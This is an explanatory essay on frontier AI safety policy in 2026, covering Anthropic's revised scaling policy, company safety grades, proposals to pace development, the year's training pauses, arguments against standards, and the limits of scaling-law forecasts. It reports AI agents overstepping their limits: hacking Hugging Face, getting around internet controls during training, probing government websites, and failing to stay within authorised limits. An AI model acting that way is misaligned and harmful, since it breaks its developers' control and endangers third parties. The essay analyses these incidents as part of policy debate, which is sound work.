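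There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety framework influenced other developers and lawmakers. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of its own, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish them. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without Anthropic.

The argument also requires Anthropic to remove more risk than it adds. If its models added one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, its example, research and lobbying would have to reduce the risk from everyone else by more than one point. Nobody has measured either amount. Amodei concedes that leading the industry also speeds it up, and thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top.

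Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is an objection to a pause by some countries but not to one that included China, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei's other reasons are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out it was wrong.

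### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to make a much firmer promise. Its original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable, and this standard did not depend on what competitors did.

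On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0. It gave three reasons, which reinforce one another. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade other companies and governments that a model had become dangerous. American politics had turned against regulation, so the government help that Anthropic had counted on wasn't coming. And some safeguards for future models seemed impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had said that a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

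Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. I find that part of its explanation persuasive, but Anthropic still retreated from the promise, even if it did so honestly.

Anthropic's current policy has one list of measures that the company plans to take whatever others do, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company moved some planned protections, such as a very high standard of security, to the second list, but did not lower any existing ones. Anthropic also promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme.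 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run from April to September.

The policy still contains commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume without that argument once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. These commitments don't cover the case that worries people most, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other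 situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

The company fears that careless rivals will pull ahead of a developer that has paused, but admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". An executive nevertheless told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post that an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The writer concedes that people easily got the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One commenter on the post says Anthropic employees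 told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

Anthropic installed the ASL-3 protections that its policy called for. But its promise lasted only until the company expected keeping it to become very expensive, which is when outsiders most needed to rely on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The ASL-3 protections show that this conclusion goes too far.

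### How the companies score

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six domains, and the institute averaged their scores. An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

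| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

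Existential safety covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its internal monitoring and its support for safety research. No company got more than a D+ for it, and six of the nine failed. The grades for safety frameworks are better but vary more widely, partly because only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one. xAI's framework sets thresholds but has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. They also found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

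The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached danger. Some cited what competitors might do. A race to the top works because companies copy each other's safeguards, but they may copy weakened pledges just as readily.

Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, says in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is harsher than the wording of Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to explain why the benefits justify the risks. But the policy allows Anthropic to go ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, if it can argue that its own models add relatively little to it.

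The index isn't neutral. Tegmark leads the institute, and Russell had already signed its call for a ban on superintelligence. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed that call and whether it took part in the institute's survey. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the critics on the panel graded more harshly than the others. Still, two indicators can't explain the gap between a C+ and an F, and the institute gave its highest grade to a company whose main retreat it condemns.

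Developers of open models, such as Mistral, have a different reason to object. One indicator covers how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, extra training that can remove them. A company that publishes an open model can do little to prevent this, though it can reply that outsiders can inspect the whole model, unlike a closed one. This is a fair objection to that indicator, but it doesn't explain why a company publishes no safety framework.

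### From pausing alone to slowing down together

The developers gave up on pausing alone and began to discuss slowing down together. Quartz (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro called for a mechanism that would let companies and governments jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development. OpenAI endorsed the same option within days, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of them would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Nobody specified what would trigger the pause or who would end it.

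In a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier", scientists and company employees asked for the means to slow development. On 12 September, Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and went further, writing that the industry must slow down now.

Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it, rather than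 that companies halt training.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this would need government support for legal reasons, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
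3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The step addresses a weakness in the frameworks: the company controls what outsiders see. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

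Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. According to the news outlet ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

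The plan most needs support from the US and Chinese governments, and both responded badly at first. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

The embedded evaluators have since arrived, but thezvi reports that the companies, which also want to protect their intellectual property, have given them less access than employees have. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment suggest the same. Embedding evaluators is still considerably better than relying on published reports, because they can look for things that the company didn't think to mention or preferred not to.

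### The pauses of 2026

While the companies discussed a joint slowdown, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI was the first leading developer to reveal such a pause and Anthropic was the second. Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's decisions.

| Date made public | Company | What it held back | What came before |
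|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack in July |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent that got around internet controls during training on 20 September |
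| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, and the next training run by six weeks | No particular incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. AP linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

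Anthropic's newest pause was in force at the start of December. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, to make it harder for AI to improve itself without human involvement. Amodei says Anthropic has already moved dozens of employees to safety work and will move more than 100 others. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company will review the delay in January and extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. In its October roadmap, Anthropic also promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework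 by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

These decisions count in favour of voluntary rules because they show that companies sometimes hold back for safety when no law forces them to. Both companies gave up time and probably money. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to how a framework is supposed to work, because OpenAI found a problem in its own tests and shelved the release.

But the first three pauses came after AI agents had done things their developers hadn't authorised. Amodei says no safety problem prompted Anthropic's November pause, yet in September he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of the two things that convinced him to slow down. Companies seem to learn from their own accidents and from each other's. Aviation became safe this way, and the approach works well when the early accidents are small, but it would fail if the first serious loss of control were too large to recover from.

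The November pause also suggests that a leading company has more room to slow down alone than Anthropic implied in February, when it argued for dropping the pledge. Anthropic had said that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals. Nine months later, it held back its next models without waiting for an agreement, only eleven days after its shares began trading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on the news. One day's trading proves little, however, and Amodei did call the delays costly. A six-week delay also costs far less than the open-ended pause in the old policy would have.

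The companies that paused were also two of the three with the highest grades in the index, and they decided for themselves when to resume. Their pauses did not restrain xAI or DeepSeek. Amodei now accepts part of this criticism. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants laws that require frontier developers to have their models tested and their risk assessments audited.

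## The case against new safety standards for scaling

Opponents of new safety standards make four arguments. Some say today's methods can't produce the runaway intelligence Tegmark fears. Others say AI is a normal technology, so governments should deal with its harms where people use it. Ball and others worry that rules written now would fail to achieve their purpose, protect the leading companies or concentrate power. The Trump administration argues that slowing down would let China take the lead.

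People often use these arguments together, but they fit together badly. If language models are a dead end, it matters much less whether China gets ahead in developing them. Several of the people who make these arguments also support some safety rules, so not all of them side with Trump.

### Doubts that today's methods lead to superintelligence

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in November 2025. Two months later he called large language models a dead end in the pursuit of superintelligence, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows* (2026). OpenAI began to release its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, but Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November that LeCun still thinks text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

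LeCun supports this by comparing a large model's training data with what a child sees. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 115 terabytes. So a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that AI has to learn how the physical world works, and that text describes only a small part of it.

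The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while people usually write down only what seems worth recording. Children born blind receive none of those 115 terabytes and still develop human intelligence. "Text alone" also no longer describes how developers train frontier models, because reinforcement learning can teach a model things nobody wrote down.

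Even if LeCun is right, his argument does little to show that standards are unnecessary. He has founded a company, AMI, and raised $1.03 billion to build systems that model the physical world, remember and plan. If it succeeds, human-level AI will arrive by another route. He also accepts that language models are becoming "really good at generating code", as The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports. Someone who can write code well can break into computers, and OpenAI's agents did so at Hugging Face without being superintelligent.

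Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, disputed in September that Astra is artificial general intelligence, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. He may be right, but a model can be dangerous without matching humans at everything.

An essay in the online magazine Persuasion responds to a call for an international treaty to ban superintelligence by disputing the idea that AI could improve itself without limit. It points out that programs have long helped to write other programs. Early languages such as Fortran spared programmers from writing out every machine instruction, and the essay describes AI that takes instructions in plain English as the logical end of that development. It also argues that almost every real process of improvement eventually levels off. The essay adds that "smarter than humans" is not a clear threshold because intelligence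 is a collection of different skills, so a machine that passes the bar exam isn't necessarily a competent lawyer.

Self-improvement would probably level off, but the critics' argument only requires that AI improve itself beyond what humans can oversee before then. Passenger aircraft stopped getting much faster in the 1960s, but by then they had already replaced ocean liners. The comparison with Fortran is also weak, because Fortran translated a programmer's instructions, whereas AI agents can now choose an approach, run the experiment and try something else if it fails.

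The essay is a better argument against a ban than against standards. It calls for independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve at least the more powerful" systems, and says regulation works best when it combines clear government standards with low administrative costs. Tegmark described a similar approach when Ball pressed him on the details.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider important but normal technologies. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, which they find in both utopian and frightening predictions. Their thesis is a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how people should treat it.

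The prediction depends on separating three stages that people tend to merge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people gradually change how they work to use the products. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of a method and the AI code editor as an example of a product. Individuals who use such an editor to make simple apps are early adopters. Each stage moves at its own speed. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in safety-critical fields, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators move slowly. A better benchmark score is evidence of progress in methods, but it is little help in predicting how soon people's lives will change.

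If the effects arrive slowly, society has time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want that response to rely mainly on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They use the example of a persuasive email. The model that writes it has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so a safety rule for the model can't separate the two. An email filter or a bank's fraud department has a better chance of telling them apart.

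Ball makes a similar point about Tegmark's sandwich comparison in the debate that The Cognitive Revolution published. A sandwich shop uses computers to order its ham and bread, but the law regulates the food, not the computers' part in making it. For biological weapons, Ball would rely on controls at physical bottlenecks. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is trying to build a pathogen, and dangerous viruses already have to stay in special laboratories. He worked on such policies in the Trump administration and thinks AI makes them more urgent.

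Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, agrees with much of this in his Windows on Theory post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He expects that AI will eventually help defenders of computer systems more than attackers, because it makes fixing bugs cheap and gives a hospital or city hall the round-the-clock security it can't afford today. He is less sure about biological weapons. Open models keep improving, so companies won't always be able to keep dangerous advice from people who want it. He therefore sees a model's refusals as a way to gain time for early detection of viruses, faster vaccines and better protective equipment.

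Supporters of resilience could make more of the fact that it doesn't depend on who caused the threat. A safety standard for OpenAI does nothing about a foreign or stolen model, but a vaccine works no matter who made the virus, and even if it arose naturally.

Critics reasonably reply, however, that harm could come before most institutions adopt AI. Hospitals and banks adopt it slowly because they have regulators, lawyers and old computer systems. Criminals have fewer such obstacles, and Barak himself says that attackers may adopt AI earlier than defenders. Some harm can also occur without any adoption, as in the attack on Hugging Face, so even if AI is a normal technology, its development needs rules.

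The thesis is also hard to test quickly. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two researchers called this strange, since one update to one product is very little evidence of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, a strong model such as Astra can't refute the thesis either. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence against the thesis.

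Narayanan and Kapoor predict that dangerous uses of AI will spread slowly, partly because of regulation. Opponents of regulation should therefore use this argument more carefully than they usually do. A government that removed the rules for medicine or aviation to speed up AI would also remove some of the protection their prediction relies on.

### Rules that miss their target or concentrate power

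Ball objects to writing safety standards before people have experience with a technology, not to the standards themselves. In his account, Americans usually build a technology, learn from using it and deal with early harms through lawsuits. That experience produces technical standards, which governments eventually turn into law. He argues that standards written without it tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. When Tegmark asked how long this process would take for AI, Ball said a decade or more, and accepted that superintelligence might come first.

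Tegmark agrees that learning from mistakes worked well for fire and cars. But he thinks some technologies are so powerful that one mistake is too many, which is why nobody waits for a mistake before regulating hydrogen bombs. The two men therefore disagree mainly about which AI systems are powerful enough to need regulation before something goes wrong.

Ball has also shown how someone might decide. In 2024 he opposed a California bill on AI models that could help cause more than $500 million of damage. He doubted that more pretraining would make a model good at designing biological weapons, but said a model capable of deliberate reasoning would change his mind. OpenAI released such a model, o1, around the time the governor vetoed the bill. Ball supported a narrower law the following year.

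Naming the evidence in advance and acting when it arrives is a good way to hold an opinion, and it would be a good way to write a law. But here the evidence came from a product that people could already use. If o1 had been far more dangerous than Ball expected, he would have changed his mind too late.

Ball also expects that the many established businesses and professions threatened by AI would use any approval system as a "cudgel" against technology that would benefit everyone else. An association of radiologists, for instance, would have a strong incentive to tell the regulator that a model was unsafe if it read X-rays well enough to threaten their work.

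Regulation can also protect the leading AI companies from smaller rivals. If meeting a standard costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 40% for one with $50 million. A law can solve most of this problem by exempting small developers, although an exemption based on training compute may also cover some frontier models.

Barak's main concern is political power. He thinks restricting access to powerful models makes misuse harder but also leaves those models with a few companies and the government. He compares a pause in development to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entrenched the advantage of the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. If a pause covered new models but not sales of existing ones, companies might compete even harder for customers before it ended.

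Barak describes how a restriction could lead to disaster. After a terrorist attack that involves AI, the US government panics and bars all new models from general use. Only the companies' researchers and the national security agencies still have the best systems, and rumours spread about what those systems can do. China begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. Barak says this story is speculative, but most stories about losing control of AI are too.

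Barak therefore wants restrictions that are "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". His position on biological and computer attacks is quite close to the critics'. But such restrictions would mostly not cover loss of control, because nobody yet knows how to measure that risk. Barak can't rule it out, but he expects warning signs. He supports research into how to verify a pause, and thinks a verified pause should be an option. Verification would be hard, partly because a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a model.

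Some people say that companies should keep very powerful models for internal use because the public can't be trusted with them. Barak replies that training the next model is among the riskiest uses, and that if a system is reliable enough for that, a company should be able to make it safe enough for the public. This argument helps the critics more than he seems to intend, because it also implies that if a company can't make a system safe enough for the public, it probably shouldn't let that system train its successor.

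Defenders of open-weight models have a more practical complaint. A law might require developers to watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty model. Mistral couldn't do either once people had downloaded the parameters, so the law would in effect ban open models, which people can now use without a large company's permission. But critics can reply that a release nobody can reverse needs more checking beforehand. Barak's own case for public access depends on monitoring. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who would risk a refusal from an American model, but not detection. The officer would have no reason to fear refusal or detection when using a downloaded model.

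### The race with China

American standards bind American companies, but Chinese developers could carry on building dangerous systems while the United States loses economic and military power. Barak accepts part of this argument. He writes that a world dominated by China under its current regime would not be free, and notes that China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

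President Trump used Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026 to argue against new rules. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he wrote about AI, and he claimed that China agreed. *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Xi said the same day that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The two governments then agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

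The agreement suggests that China is willing to discuss AI safety, but not that it would slow down. Those statements don't limit what either country may build, and they don't require a test before release. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu says the channel's value will depend on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if one country's AI agents got into the other's infrastructure. It is unclear how either government could show that it hadn't ordered an attack. A hotline would help, but only after the agents had escaped.

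Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But at the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

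The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety but doesn't specify the guardrails. Bessent's account covers only military use, so the broader claim needs better evidence.

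Xi's support for coordination may not mean much either. China wants the United States to relax its limits on chip exports, and it can speak favorably about safety without committing to anything. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The talks do not refute the race argument, but the administration's own statements weaken it. Bessent says Chinese companies can buy only Nvidia's second-tier chip and are probably many years behind in making their own. In November the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If that puts American developers a year ahead, a six-week safety review won't lose them the race. A lead in chips may not mean an equal lead in models, and Bessent also warns of "dangerous" Chinese models already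 used for cyberattacks. Still, anyone who opposes a standard because of China should say how long the delay would be and how large the lead is.

Some standards would even protect America's lead over China. A Chinese company that stole the parameters of an American model would catch up immediately, without needing the chips to train it. A rule that made American developers guard their models better would take money and time to follow, but it would make such theft much harder.

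### What a delay costs

In the earlier example of a company's risky release, a large enough benefit to outsiders made the release worthwhile for society too. Opponents of standards are right to object that delay would postpone such benefits. Amodei is thinking of cures for disease, and the Persuasion essay adds that AI might protect people from other disasters. The same skills that could help design a deadly virus could help make a vaccine against all such viruses.

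But a delay usually only postpones a benefit, so the comparison to make is between the risk that a month of delay removes and the benefit that people forgo in that month. A delay is worthwhile when:

r × L > b

In this inequality, r is the average reduction in the chance of an accident per month of delay, L is the loss to everyone if the accident happens, and b is the benefit everyone forgoes each month. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an accident would cause a loss of 10,000, its chance is 1%, and the model would bring benefits of 10 a month. A two-month review that halves the risk lowers expected losses by 50 and benefits by 20, so it is worthwhile. If the same review takes a year, it still lowers expected losses by 50 but lowers benefits by 120, so society would do better without it. The two cases differ only in how quickly the review reduces the risk.

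A pause during which nobody learns anything removes no risk, so it fails this test no matter how dangerous the model is. This is a good reason to prefer standards that specify what a company must show over a fixed six-month pause.

The answer also depends on how likely and how severe the disaster is. With the 0.01% that Ball gave as his chance of disaster, even a perfect review would prevent an expected loss of only 1, enough to justify about three days of delay. If the accident caused a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the same review would justify ten months of delay. The dispute about superintelligence therefore matters a great deal to the dispute about delay, because people who think the worst case is a bad cyberattack and people who think it is human extinction can reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on every other number.

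Tegmark also disputes the size of the benefit. He points out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already helps researchers look for drugs, and he believes self-driving cars could soon save more than a million lives a year. His standards would allow such tools, so in his view delaying superintelligence would delay only the benefits it could add to theirs. Ball would reply that these added benefits could be large, since he expects more general systems to compress a century of progress in some sciences into a decade or less.

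A standard's effect also depends on which companies it covers. If a review delays an American model for ten months while a Chinese company releases an equally dangerous one after two, most of the risk remains and Americans lose the benefits of their own model during the delay. If the Chinese company is three years behind, the review has time to reduce the risk.

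## Can the abilities of a larger model be predicted?

Safety reviews before training and the companies' own frameworks both need some idea of what a new model will be able to do. Developers can forecast a larger model's average error quite well, but they are much worse at forecasting the abilities that worry critics, such as whether it will be able to break into a hospital's network.

### What a scaling law predicts

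Developers train a series of small models, measure the loss of each and fit a curve through the results. They then extend the curve to the large model, which they can afford to train only once. The usual curve is:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

In this formula, C is the training compute and L(C) is the loss, the model's average prediction error. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The rest, aC^(−b), is the reducible error. The number a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

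The exponent b is small. With b = 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the error takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly a million times as much. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, that increase would take between eight and nine years.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found an exponent of about 0.054 for compute, but its formula left out the floor, L∞. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that this omission can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. If b were 0.1, halving the reducible error would take only about a thousand times the compute.

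Nobody derived these curves from a theory. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model. It offers the first that can, but only for the case where data is the limit, and the theory was checked on small models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the law a local empirical model, because the slope can change from one range or training method to another. The 2020 paper itself predicted that its laws would fail far beyond the sizes it studied, where its formula for compute contradicted its formula for data.

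A scaling law is a bit like a growth chart for children. It works well within the range of the data it was fitted to and somewhat beyond it, and the people who use it don't fully know why.

### Why average error says little about a particular ability

The loss is an average over all the test text, including recipes, football reports and legal contracts. If one token in a million concerned how to make a nerve agent, a model could go from useless to expert on those tokens and the average would hardly move. The loss also gives a wrong comma the same weight as a wrong digit in a dose.

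Many dangerous tasks also have a lot of steps. Someone who breaks into a network has to find a weakness, get in, obtain a password and so on, and one failure can end the attempt. If a model succeeds at each step independently with probability p and can't repair a mistake, it completes a 50-step task with probability p^50.

| Chance of success at each step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 500-step task |
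|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Steady gains can look sudden. A developer who gave the first model the 50-step task 100 times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. After seeing none, the developer would naturally conclude that the model lacked the ability. After two improvements that each cut the error rate per step tenfold, the model would nearly always succeed.

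Someone who knew the number of steps and the model's chance of success at each one could have predicted the jump. Such a prediction is hard for a real attack because the steps differ in difficulty and the attacker may find a shorter route. Models can also notice and correct mistakes. If the first model caught and corrected half of its errors, its chance of success at each step would rise from 90% to 95%, and its chance of completing the whole task would rise from 0.5% to about 8%.

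### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. The paper also asks whether further scaling would produce more emergent abilities, which made it important to people who worry about dangerous abilities.

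Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that emergence was a "mirage" that appears only under certain ways of scoring, according to *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024). If a test of long multiplication gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model that gets most digits right scores zero. If the test gives credit for each correct digit, the sudden jump may become a gradual improvement. For a 50-digit answer in which each digit is independently correct with probability p, the average score is p^50 under the first method and p under the second.

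The 2024 paper contradicts Schaeffer and colleagues. It describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. The larger model therefore has an ability that the smaller one lacks, although the problem is artificial. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that smoother scores remove only some of the jumps. In some cases, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting values, only some runs learn the ability.

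Schaeffer and colleagues' point gives forecasters a reason to measure the individual steps of a task as well as the whole task. It is less reassuring about safety than people sometimes suggest, because what matters to the victim of an attack is whether the whole attack works, and models can still go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a generation or two.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested how often forecasts of task performance work, using 46 tasks from an earlier study. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores improve smoothly as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

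Small changes in the setup also mattered. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may remove some of the irregularity. In one case, no trend appeared because the models being compared had losses that were too similar.

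More recent results are better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network on the past scores of open models and used it to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. The network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard fitted curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) more modestly predicted how high the best models with a given amount of pretraining compute would score after further training, rather than what a particular model would score. It did this by estimating the score that 98% of models at that level of compute don't exceed.

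They fitted this boundary on older open-weight models and checked it on newer ones. It held up well on four of six tests, where the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was maths. They put the attainable score on a hard maths test at 54% for 10²⁴ FLOP, but newer models kept exceeding the boundary that older ones had set.

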